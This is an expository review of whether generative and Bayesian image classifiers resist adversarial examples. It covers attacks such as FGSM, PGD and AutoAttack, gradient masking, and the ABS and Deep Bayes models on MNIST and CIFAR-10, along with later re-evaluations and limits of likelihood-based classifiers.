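# Generative and Bayesian Classifiers as a Defence Against Adversarial Examples, from MNIST to ImageNet and COCO

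## Adversarial examples and two meanings of a Bayesian classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which give pictures labels such as "panda" or "truck". A classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel an altered copy that looks the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that examples made to fool one network often fool others with different architectures or training data, so the errors are hard to attribute to chance features of a single training run.

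Most classifiers in use are discriminative, which means they directly learn p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. Researchers have hoped that two other kinds of classifier would be robust to adversarial examples by design. One kind models what the images of each class look like, and the other averages the predictions of many plausible models. Both are called "Bayesian", but for different reasons, and the arguments for their robustness also differ.

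### How an attacker finds one

A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss. Both use gradients. The attacker's gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss and how fast the loss rises.

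The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss L. In a demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, an ε the size of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image changed the label.

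Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes are enough because their effects add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.03 and m = 0.01, the shift is about 0.9 for a 32 × 32 colour image (3,072 values) and about 45 for a 224 × 224 one (150,528 values). Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out because it is unrelated to the weights. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the attack to work.

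Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that repeats the step many times at a smaller size, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the image back inside the permitted range of change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from many random points near the original image and found that the runs ended at similar loss values. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

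### The pictures and the size of the change

Four datasets carry most of the evidence about generative and Bayesian classifiers.

| Dataset | Typical image | Values per image | Classes | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | Name a handwritten digit |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | Name an animal or vehicle |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 after cropping, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | Name the main object |
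| COCO | about 640 × 480, colour | about 920,000 | 80 | Find the objects in an everyday scene |

The number of classes matters as much as the number of pixels, because a classifier that scores an image separately under every class computes a hundred times as many scores per image on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. COCO poses a different problem, because one photograph can contain a person, a dog and a bicycle and so has no single correct label.

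The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make, usually defined by a limit on their size. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8/255 under ℓ∞ means that no value may change by more than 8 on the original scale. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, raising some and lowering others.

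An ℓ2 limit instead caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker move every value by about 2.3/255, or move a single value by half its range. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids. A change that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, well over 0.5, while the single large change breaks the ℓ∞ limit.

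The usual ℓ∞ limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 for ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The MNIST limit is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 one, but people can still read the digits because almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. But Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which leaves no information for a classifier to use.

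### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack within a stated limit. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

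Gradient masking is the most common reason a classifier's robustness is overestimated. The classifier looks robust because its gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 network with logits so extreme that the probability of its chosen class was almost exactly 1. In computer arithmetic, the gradient of the usual loss then rounded to zero for nearly every pixel. An improved version of PGD using that loss only reduced accuracy from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while the paper's full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, was enough to give ordinary PGD a usable gradient again.

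The problem was common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defences from one leading conference relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. The causes included randomness at prediction time and long chains of network evaluations, through which gradients shrink towards zero or grow very large. Classifiers built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can have both problems. Attackers can get around both. They handle randomness, for example, by averaging the gradient over many random draws. The paper also lists signs of a faulty attack, such as failing to reach 100% success with no limit on the size of the perturbation, or missing adversarial examples that random guessing finds. A defence that withstands such an attack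 has not been shown to be robust.

Researchers therefore call for adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Even these can miss weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose evaluations had already attempted adaptive attacks, and concluded that such attacks always need tuning by hand.

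AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, is Croce and Hein's attempt to automate as much as possible. It has four parts:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size and uses the usual loss;
- the same method with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published models without randomness, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable evaluation.

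Croce and Hein themselves called AutoAttack a minimal test, and that caveat matters for the classifiers discussed here. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack but excludes defences that depend on randomness or optimisation loops at prediction time. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that adaptive attacks frequently break such defences, and that testing them properly takes more care and money. A good AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a diffusion-based classifier than for an ordinary network.

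### Adversarial training, the method to beat

Adversarial training is the simplest response to all this: attack the network while it is learning, and teach it the right answers. For each batch of images, an attack such as PGD finds altered versions that raise the current network's loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights to classify those versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a nested problem,

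min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the weights and δ for the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the defender's. The quality of the inner attack matters. At large limits, networks that trained only against the one-step attack showed no robustness to PGD at all. With PGD inside the loop, Mądry and colleagues reached 98.8% clean and 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and 87.3% and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

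Those numbers have held up, which is rare in this field. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model from the same group, its accuracy under attack was 44.04%. The method has also improved a good deal. Huang and colleagues report 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model. On ImageNet at 4/255, they report 76.30% clean and 56.42% robust accuracy.

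However, adversarial training requires a large network and a lot of computation, and protection against ℓ∞ changes carries over only partly to other kinds of change. It also lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training, about eight points more than with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, finds that recent models have narrowed this gap but that it remains substantial, especially on harder datasets. Much of the appeal of the Bayesian approaches is that a method that was robust without training on attacks would avoid many of these problems.

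### Bayes' rule applied to a model of images

A generative classifier turns the usual question around. It estimates p(x|y), how likely this image is among images of class y, and gets to a label through Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′)

The sum runs over all classes y′, and the prior p(y) is the probability of class y before seeing the image. Suppose a digit must be a "3" or an "8", each with a prior of 0.5, and the model gives the image a likelihood of 0.008 as a "3" and 0.002 as an "8". Then the probability of "3" is (0.008 × 0.5) / (0.008 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 0.5) = 0.004 / 0.005 = 0.8.

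Suppose an attacker alters the image so that both likelihoods fall by a factor of a thousand, to 0.000008 and 0.000002. Bayes' rule still gives 0.8 for "3", because the common factor cancels. But the denominator, the overall likelihood of the image, has dropped from 0.005 to 0.000005. A discriminative classifier does not provide this warning.

The example shows two ways a generative classifier might resist an attack. Natural images of a class presumably fill only a thin region of the space of possible images, and adversarial examples, on this view, lie outside it. An altered "3" should still be closer to the region of the 3s than to that of the 8s, so the classifier labels it correctly. Failing that, the image should be unlikely under every class, and the classifier can refuse to answer. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, rejected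 any image whose likelihood fell too far below the average for the training data. An attacker could fool a perfect model of this kind without being rejected only by making an image that really does look like an 8.

The model may not be perfect. An attacker works against the likelihoods it computes, and nothing guarantees that these match the true ones far from any training image. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier work with synthetic spheres had challenged the assumption that adversarial examples lie outside the region of natural data.

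### A distribution over weights

The other meaning of "Bayesian" concerns uncertainty about the model itself. Ordinary training settles on one set of weights, although many different sets would fit the training data about equally well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over weights and averages its predictions over that distribution:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Here D is the training data and p(θ|D) is the probability of the weights θ given that data. The result is the posterior predictive, which implementations approximate with a limited number of sampled networks.

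The intuition is that networks that agree near the training data need not agree elsewhere. Suppose five sampled networks each give a clean "3" a probability of about 0.97 of being a 3. On an altered copy, they might give 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. The average is 0.5, and the system can decline to answer because the networks disagree. However, an attacker can take the gradient of the average as easily as that of one network, and *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) found that simple attacks of this sort defeat Bayesian neural networks.

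The two ideas are independent. A generative classifier normally has a single fixed set of weights, and a Bayesian neural network is normally discriminative, so evidence against one idea is not evidence against the other.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a rough version of each approach in 2014, on MNIST with ε = 0.25. Their generative model was a deep Boltzmann machine that classified digits by its own inference, with no discriminative network on top that could account for the errors. It misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of adversarial ones. For the averaging approach, they trained twelve networks from different random seeds as a crude stand-in for a distribution over weights. Under an attack on the whole group, the error rate was 91.1%, compared with 89.4% for a single network of the same type. They concluded that being generative is not sufficient, but left open whether some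 other form of generative training might do better.

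## Class-conditional autoencoders on MNIST

*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) argued that MNIST was still far from solved, despite the strong ℓ∞ results of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, then the best defence on the dataset. Training against ℓ∞ changes had given that network little protection against other kinds of change. Under ℓ0, which counts the pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes, an attacker needed to change a median of 4 of the 784 pixels to fool it, compared with 9 for an ordinary, undefended network. Under ℓ2, the median change that fooled the adversarially trained network had a length of 1.4, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary one.

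Even the ℓ∞ result was less impressive than it looked. Since MNIST is nearly black and white, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 removes most small changes. An ordinary network with this rounding step kept 64% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and the median change needed to fool it was 0.34, the same as for the adversarially trained network.

Schott and colleagues proposed a generative classifier called analysis by synthesis (ABS). It tries to reconstruct the image as each digit from 0 to 9 and picks the digit that gives the best reconstruction.

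### One autoencoder per digit

ABS gets its reconstructions from variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, called the latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The codes in ABS have only 8 numbers, far too few to store a 784-pixel image, so they have to capture the main ways examples of a digit differ, such as slant or stroke width.

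The encoder outputs a normal distribution q(z|x) over codes rather than a single code, and training pulls these distributions towards one fixed distribution p(z), a standard normal. A code drawn at random from p(z) should then decode to a plausible digit, so the decoder and p(z) together define a probability for every possible image:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

The integral runs over every possible code, so nobody can compute it exactly. But one can multiply and divide by q(z|x) inside the integral, which turns it into an average over the encoder's codes, and then use the fact that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The result is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

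log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

E is the average over codes drawn from q(z|x). The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the image well from those codes. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z) and penalises codes that would be unusual under p(z). Training adjusts both networks to raise the right-hand side.

ABS has ten class-conditional autoencoders, one for each digit. The one for "3" is trained only on 3s, so its ELBO estimates log p(x|y = 3), the likelihood used in Bayes' rule.

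There is a weak point in this scheme. The encoder is an ordinary neural network, and an attacker could alter a 3 so that the encoder for "3" proposes a bad code. The 3 would then get a poor score even though its decoder could have reproduced the image perfectly well. Schott and colleagues therefore use the encoder only for training. At test time, the classifier searches for the best code directly: for each digit it tries 8,000 random codes, takes the best of them, and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score for digit y is

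ℓ(x, y) = max over z of [ −‖G(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − penalty(z) ] + C

where G(z) is the image that the decoder for y makes from z, the penalty is the divergence term from the ELBO, σ sets how heavily reconstruction errors count, and C is a constant.

The last step turns the ten scores into probabilities. Under Bayes' rule alone, an image that fits no digit could still get a confident label. ABS adds a small constant to each class's likelihood to prevent this. When every likelihood is tiny, the constant dominates and each digit gets a probability near 10%. To test the effect, Schott and colleagues adjusted random noise to raise the probability of a chosen digit to 90%. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks confidently labelled unrecognisable images made this way, but ABS did not.

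Binary ABS, a variant of ABS, rounds the pixels to 0 or 1 at test time and multiplies each class's score by a number close to 1 to improve clean accuracy.

### A guaranteed distance for each image

The ABS score depends on the image only through its distance to images the decoders can produce, which makes it possible to calculate how far an attacker has to move the image.

Let r be the distance between the image and its reconstruction as the correct digit, and let d be the distance to the nearest image that a wrong digit's decoder can make. A change of length ε can increase the first distance to at most r + ε and reduce the second to no less than d − ε. If we leave out the penalty on codes, the correct digit still wins as long as r + ε < d − ε, which gives

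ε < (d − r) / 2

Suppose an image of a "3" is at distance 2 from its best reconstruction as a 3, and at least 4 from anything the other nine decoders can produce. Then no attack can change the label with a perturbation smaller than 1. The paper's bound also includes the penalty terms and takes the smallest value over the nine wrong digits.

Averaged over the MNIST test set, the guaranteed ℓ2 distance was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. An earlier method had guaranteed 0.48 at similar clean accuracy. These distances are small. A change of 0.690 is equivalent to moving a single pixel about two-thirds of the way from blank to ink. The same reasoning gave a median ℓ∞ guarantee of 0.06, a fifth of the usual limit.

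The guarantee holds only if d is the true minimum over all codes, but the search can only find a good candidate. If a wrong digit's decoder can produce a closer image than the search found, the stated distance is too large. Schott and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the codes have few dimensions and the decoders are smooth. Repeated runs with different random seeds gave a standard error of only 0.005, which is reasonable evidence, though not proof, that the search works.

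### How ABS did under attack

Attacks give an upper bound on robustness. Schott and colleagues ran a large set of attacks on each model and kept the smallest successful change for each image. Some attacks followed gradients, either exact or estimated from small changes to the input. Others used only the classifier's final label or reused adversarial examples from a different network. For ℓ0, they devised an attack that adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores as many pixels as possible.

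They also built an attack specifically for ABS, called Latent Descent. It finds the wrong digit whose model best fits the image and moves the image towards that model's reconstruction, 1% of the way at a time, until the predicted label changes.

Each pair of figures in the table gives the median size of the smallest successful change, then the robust accuracy at the limit in the column heading. An ℓ2 limit of 1.5 is just enough to turn two blank pixels into ink.

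| Model | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, limit 1.5 | ℓ∞, limit 0.3 | ℓ0, limit 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

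Schott and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art robustness under all three measures, which is true only if one counts ABS and Binary ABS together. ABS is far ahead under ℓ2, but its accuracy drops to 8% at the standard ℓ∞ limit. Binary ABS does well under ℓ∞ and ℓ0 but is about level with the adversarially trained network under ℓ2. Some of its ℓ∞ robustness must come from the rounding, since rounding alone made an ordinary network much more robust.

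Which model does better also depends on the perturbation limit. The adversarially trained network beats Binary ABS by 88% to 77% at 0.3, the limit it was trained for, but Schott and colleagues report that a limit of 0.35 would strongly favour Binary ABS.

Many of the adversarial examples for ABS looked halfway between two digits, so a person might hesitate over them too. By contrast, the changes that fooled the adversarially trained network were visible but made little sense to people.

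It is harder to say how much of the measured robustness is real. The search at test time blocks the direct computation of gradients, and Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. They designed Latent Descent to compensate, but it was not their strongest attack. On its own it gave a median ℓ2 distance of 2.7 for ABS and 2.6 for Binary ABS, while all the attacks together gave 2.3 and 1.3. Since general-purpose attacks halved the distance for Binary ABS, a better purpose-built attack might well reduce it further. For ABS under ℓ2, the mean guaranteed lower bound is 0.690 and the median upper bound from the attacks is 2.3, a gap of roughly a factor of three, although a mean and a median are not directly comparable.

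### When the digit really does change

A classifier can also be too stable. If someone turns an 8 into a 3 with a few strokes, the label ought to change, but a standard robustness test counts the new label as an error.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports an experiment in which 40 people labelled MNIST digits altered to look like other digits. When the alterations were generated automatically under the ℓ0 metric, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 55 of 100 images, and the median successful alteration changed 25 pixels. This is below the median ℓ0 distance of 36 pixels for Binary ABS, so a label that stays the same after 36 pixels change is not always correct.

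The ℓ∞ results are worse. Binary ABS had a measured robust accuracy of 60% at a limit of 0.4. But when images were changed within that limit so that people read them as a different digit, it agreed with people only 8% of the time, compared with 18% for ABS and 51% for an ordinary undefended network. The adversarially trained networks in the comparison also did worse than the undefended one, so the problem isn't limited to generative classifiers.

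The result is more of a problem for generative classifiers, though, because the argument for them was that an attacker would have to draw a convincing 3 to get the label "3". People accepted these images as the new digit, but ABS mostly gave them some other label. Although the number of images is small, the gap between 8% and 51% is hard to attribute to chance alone. It suggests that the decoders had learned how MNIST digits look, which is narrower than what people will accept as a digit.

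### Deep Bayes

Li and colleagues developed a generative classifier, deep Bayes, at about the same time. It also uses variational autoencoders, but it replaces the long search with an estimate that needs much less computation. They also asked whether it matters how the model connects the image, the label and the latent code, which Schott and colleagues had not.

The comparison covers seven structures, each of which describes an order for producing the image, the label and the code. GBZ draws a code first, then draws the label and the image separately from that code. GFY, which corresponds to ABS, draws a label, then a code that suits the label, and then an image from both. Three of the seven are discriminative, meaning that they go from the image to the label, or at least predict the label directly from the image and the code. In two of these, the probability of the image cancels out of the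 prediction, so the classifier doesn't measure whether the image resembles anything in the training data.

All seven use an encoder that takes a candidate label as well as the image, and proposes codes on the assumption that the label is correct. The classifier then needs the joint probability p(x, y), and it estimates this by importance sampling:

p(x, y) ≈ (1/K) Σ p(x, z, y) / q(z|x, y)

The sum is over K codes drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z|x, y). The encoder produces some codes much more often than others, and dividing by q corrects for this by giving frequent codes less weight each time they appear. Applying Bayes' rule to the ten estimates gives the class probabilities.

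Li and colleagues used K = 10 codes per class, so a digit image requires 100 codes in total, whereas ABS evaluates 80,000 before its gradient steps begin. However, deep Bayes keeps the encoder at test time, which Schott and colleagues had removed so that it could not be attacked. Using only ten random codes per class also makes the predictions noisy, which mattered later.

Li and colleagues added three rules for rejecting suspicious images:

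- Marginal detection rejects an image with a low overall likelihood p(x).
- Logit detection rejects an image with a low joint probability p(x, y) for the predicted class. A decent 7 that the classifier calls a 2 might pass the marginal rule but fail this one.
- Divergence detection compares the class probabilities with their average over training images of the predicted class, and rejects the image if they differ too much. A prediction of 55% "4" and 45% "9" is an example. This rule also works for discriminative classifiers.

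For the tests, they set each threshold so that the rule would reject 5% of clean training images.

### Results on digits, and on aeroplanes and frogs

Deep Bayes models had clean accuracies of about 97% or more on MNIST. Li and colleagues also tested them on the aeroplane and frog classes of CIFAR-10, to check that any robustness was not specific to digits. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD and then under a variant that adds momentum to its steps. The ℓ∞ limits are 0.3 for digits and 0.05 (about 13/255) for the two-class task.

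| Model | Order of production | MNIST | Aeroplane or frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ (generative) | code; label from code; image from both | 7.7% / 9.0% | 67.7% / 58.1% |
| GFY (generative) | label; code from label; image from both | 5.6% / 6.8% | 67.9% / 59.5% |
| GBZ (generative) | code; label and image separately from code | 32.5% / 5.6% | 83.9% / 71.5% |
| GBY (generative) | label; code from label; image from code | 9.0% / 1.5% | 67.3% / 56.5% |
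| DFX (discriminative) | image; code from image; label from both | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| DFZ (discriminative) | code; image from code; label from both | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| DBX (discriminative) | image; code from image; label from code | 6.0% / 19.7% | 4.2% / 6.1% |
| Bayesian neural network | none | 0.5% / 0.1% | 19.7% / 18.7% |

These accuracies are far below the 89.3% from adversarial training on digits. Even GBZ, the apparent exception at 32.5%, falls to 5.6% under the momentum attack. Judged by the lower figure for each model, the generative classifiers are no better than the discriminative DBX at a limit of 0.3. At the milder limit of 0.2 they do better, keeping between 23% and 38% under the more damaging of the two attacks, compared with 18% for DBX and 7% for the Bayesian neural network.

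The two-class results support the generative models much more clearly, but these models were less accurate on clean images, at 89% to 92% compared with 95% to 97% for the others. Li and colleagues also ran the attacks only on the 1,577 images that every model had classified correctly before the attacks.

Detection showed the opposite pattern, working better on MNIST than on the two-class task. Against PGD at 0.3 on MNIST, the marginal rule caught 84% of the successful attacks on GBZ and the logit rule caught 92%. On the two-class task at a limit of 0.1, the same rules caught only 14% and 17%, although the changes were visible. Li and colleagues suspected that the likelihood caused the low detection rates. Their models score an image by its squared pixel error, which is a poor guide to whether two natural images look alike.

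Li and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. Attacks with estimated gradients and attacks transferred from other networks both did less damage than PGD with exact gradients, so they concluded that masking was unlikely to explain the results. They also tested an attacker who knew about both the random codes and the detector, at a perturbation limit of 0.2 on MNIST. Accounting for the random codes alone cut GBZ's accuracy from 57% to 36%. When the attacker also tried to evade the logit rule, detection could be cut to 22%, but only if accuracy rose to 71%. They took this as evidence that an attacker could beat the classifier or the detector but not both.

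### Ten classes, and help from a discriminative network

Neither system worked well on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. In a preliminary experiment, ABS classified only 54% of clean test images correctly. Li and colleagues reported less than 50% for two of their generative models, GFZ and GFY. *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) still gave the accuracy of classifiers built on variational autoencoders as "below 50%". Ordinary networks get well over 90%. A classifier that misclassifies about half of clean images is of little use, however robust it is. There have also been difficulties with other kinds of likelihood model on CIFAR-10.

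Li and colleagues' remedy was to model features instead of pixels. They ran each image through the early and middle layers of VGG16, an ordinary network with 93.59% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. These layers turn the image into a list of features, numbers that are useful for telling the classes apart, and the generative classifier modelled the features of each class. Clean accuracy rose to between 88% and 93%, depending on the classifier's structure and the choice of layer, and robust accuracy under the attacks they tried was much better than for VGG16 alone.

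This solves the accuracy problem by giving up part of the original argument. An attacker now only has to make an aeroplane's VGG16 features look like a frog's, rather than make the aeroplane itself look like a frog. Small pixel changes can do this in a network like VGG16. Li and colleagues saw the risk and wrote that the combined model was unlikely to withstand every attack.

### The re-evaluation

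Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences in 2020, including Deep Bayes. They used the original code and trained models to test GBZ, which Li and colleagues had found the most robust. They tested the MNIST model at a limit of 0.3 and the CIFAR-10 model with VGG16 features at 8/255. The published results already gave one reason for suspicion, because the original attacks had not brought accuracy to zero even at limits as large as 0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10.

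Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. The divergence rule, which had been the best detector, caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack was not designed to evade it. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted the classifier and detector together, they succeeded every time on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, each adversarial image succeeded about 90% of the time. The shortfall probably had little to do with robustness, since GBZ's ten random codes made it so erratic that it misclassified even clean test digits 5% to 10% of the time. Repeatedly submitting the same unaltered digit was enough to fool it. With the random draws fixed, which did not affect clean accuracy, the attack succeeded every time on MNIST too. The robustness claim therefore failed on MNIST as well as CIFAR-10, and the supposed trade-off between fooling the classifier and evading the detector was only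 a limitation of the earlier attack.

Tramèr and colleagues also examined the terms in GBZ's class scores. One term measures how well the model reproduces the image, and another measures how well it predicts the label from the code. Only the label term differed much between classes, so the likelihood of the image, on which the argument for robustness rests, contributed very little to the decision. This makes GBZ a poor test of the generative approach, though it was the approach's most successful example at the time.

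The remedy is still in use, although the original result did not hold up. Zhao and colleagues gave a similar classifier both the image and its VGG features, and reported more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a perturbation size of 0.05. They tested it with PGD and the fast gradient sign method, and GBZ on VGG16 features still appears in their comparison as a fairly robust baseline. That model had also looked robust under standard attacks in 2019, so their figures are weak evidence of robustness.

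Tramèr and colleagues did not attack ABS, and only asked, in an exercise for the reader, whether their methods would carry over. They may not carry over directly, because ABS has no label term that could outweigh the reconstruction error, no encoder at test time, and a guaranteed distance within which no attack can succeed if the search for codes works as claimed. But that distance averages 0.690, and the evidence that ABS is robust beyond it comes only from the attacks of 2018.

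## Likelihood-based classifiers on CIFAR-10

ABS and Deep Bayes both relied on variational autoencoders, which give only a lower bound on an image's likelihood and classified about half of CIFAR-10 correctly. The generative approach might still have been sound if the autoencoders were too weak for photographs. Researchers have since built classifiers from much stronger image models, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen to 95%, but robustness has not risen with it.

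In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained the same kind of model on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and investigated why it behaved so differently on the two.

### Invertible networks as classifiers

They used a normalizing flow, a network made entirely of reversible steps. It turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length, and each z corresponds to exactly one image. Training shapes the network so that z follows a simple distribution, usually a normal one. The likelihood of the image is then exact:

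log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|

J is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to x, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches the space around x. In one dimension, if the network doubles distances near x, the probability in a short interval around x spreads over an interval twice as long around z. The density at x is therefore twice the density at z.

Fetaya and colleagues started from Glow, a flow designed for images, and gave each class its own normal distribution over z. Each image has ten likelihoods, one per class, and Bayes' rule turns them into class probabilities. The stretching term is the same for every class and cancels, so the decision depends only on how well z fits each class's distribution.

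They compared three ways of training this classifier:

- Base training maximises log p(x|y), the likelihood of each training image under its correct class.
- Reweighted training minimises −log p(x|y)/D − log p(y|x), where D is the number of values in the image. The second term is the ordinary classification loss. On CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, this makes the label count roughly 3,000 times as much, relative to the image, as it does in a plain likelihood.
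- Split training reserves a small part of z for the label and treats it like the logits of an ordinary classifier. The rest of z describes the image.

The table gives clean accuracy and then bits per value, the usual measure of likelihood for images. Bits per value is the number of bits an ideal compression program based on the model would need for each pixel value, so lower is better. An uncompressed image uses 8 bits per value.

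| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.9% / 0.95 | 56.8% / 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 99.0% / 1.10 | 83.2% / 3.54 |
| Split | 99.3% / 1.00 | 84.0% / 3.53 |

The base model assigns CIFAR-10 images the highest likelihood but classifies them least accurately. Fetaya and colleagues found the same pattern beyond flows, in PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. It reached 3.05 bits per value but only 25.48% accuracy. Weighting the classification loss heavily raised accuracy to 85.78% but worsened the likelihood to 3.34 bits per value.

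### How little the label counts in a likelihood

A rough count of bits explains why good likelihoods can go with such poor accuracy. At about 3 bits per value, a CIFAR-10 image costs 3 × 3,072 ≈ 9,200 bits. Its label is one of ten, so it carries at most log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits. The cost of the image and label together is

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The second term is zero for a perfect classifier. For a model that ignores the label and gives every class a probability of 1/10, it is 3.3 bits, or about 0.001 bits per value when spread over the whole image. The table above gives likelihoods to two decimal places, so a model could lose its entire ability to classify without a visible change in that column.

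The label makes up an even smaller share of the total bits for larger images. A 256 × 256 colour image from ImageNet has 196,608 values and takes about 590,000 bits to encode at the same rate. With 1,000 classes, the label carries at most 10 bits, or 0.00005 bits per value. Its share falls from about one part in 2,800 for CIFAR-10 to one part in 59,000, even though there are a hundred times as many classes. This is because the number of bits for the image grows with the number of pixels, while the number for the label grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes.

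Fetaya and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. They write that a uniform guess over C classes adds log C to the loss, which is negligible next to the loss from modelling the image, and that the loss from a confident mistake has no upper limit. If a model gives the correct class a probability of one in a million, the loss is 20 bits, six times that of a uniform guess over CIFAR-10's ten classes. A model that can't predict labels reliably therefore achieves a lower loss by spreading probability across the classes than by concentrating it on one.

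Their results fit this explanation. Reweighting raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 26 points but increased the negative log-likelihood by 0.07 bits per value, or about 215 bits per image. Perfect label prediction can reduce it by at most 3.3 bits per image, so training on likelihood alone does not favour this trade-off.

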